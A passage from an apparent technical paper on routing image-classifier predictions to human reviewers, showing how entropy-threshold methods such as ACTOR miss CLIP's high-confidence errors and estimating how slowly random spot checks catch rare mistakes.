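Most of these methods send people the images on which the model has low confidence, so they miss its high-confidence errors. In the earlier example with the labels "horse", "leopard" and "jaguar", CLIP labelled a zebra as a horse with a probability of 98%. The entropy of that prediction is 0.13, below ACTOR's threshold of 0.2, so ACTOR would accept it without sending the image to a person. These methods can also miss errors caused by misleading text in an image, since the multimodal models it misled remained highly confident.

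Safaei and Patel's correction recovers some of these images, but only if CLIP neglects a category on the label list, so it can't help with the zebra. Random checks can find any kind of error, however confident the model is, but they find rare ones slowly. If 50 of the 10,000 daily images are confident errors, checking a fifth of the accepted images takes up to 2,000 reviews a day and catches about ten of the errors. Checking 1% takes about 100 reviews a day and catches one every two days.
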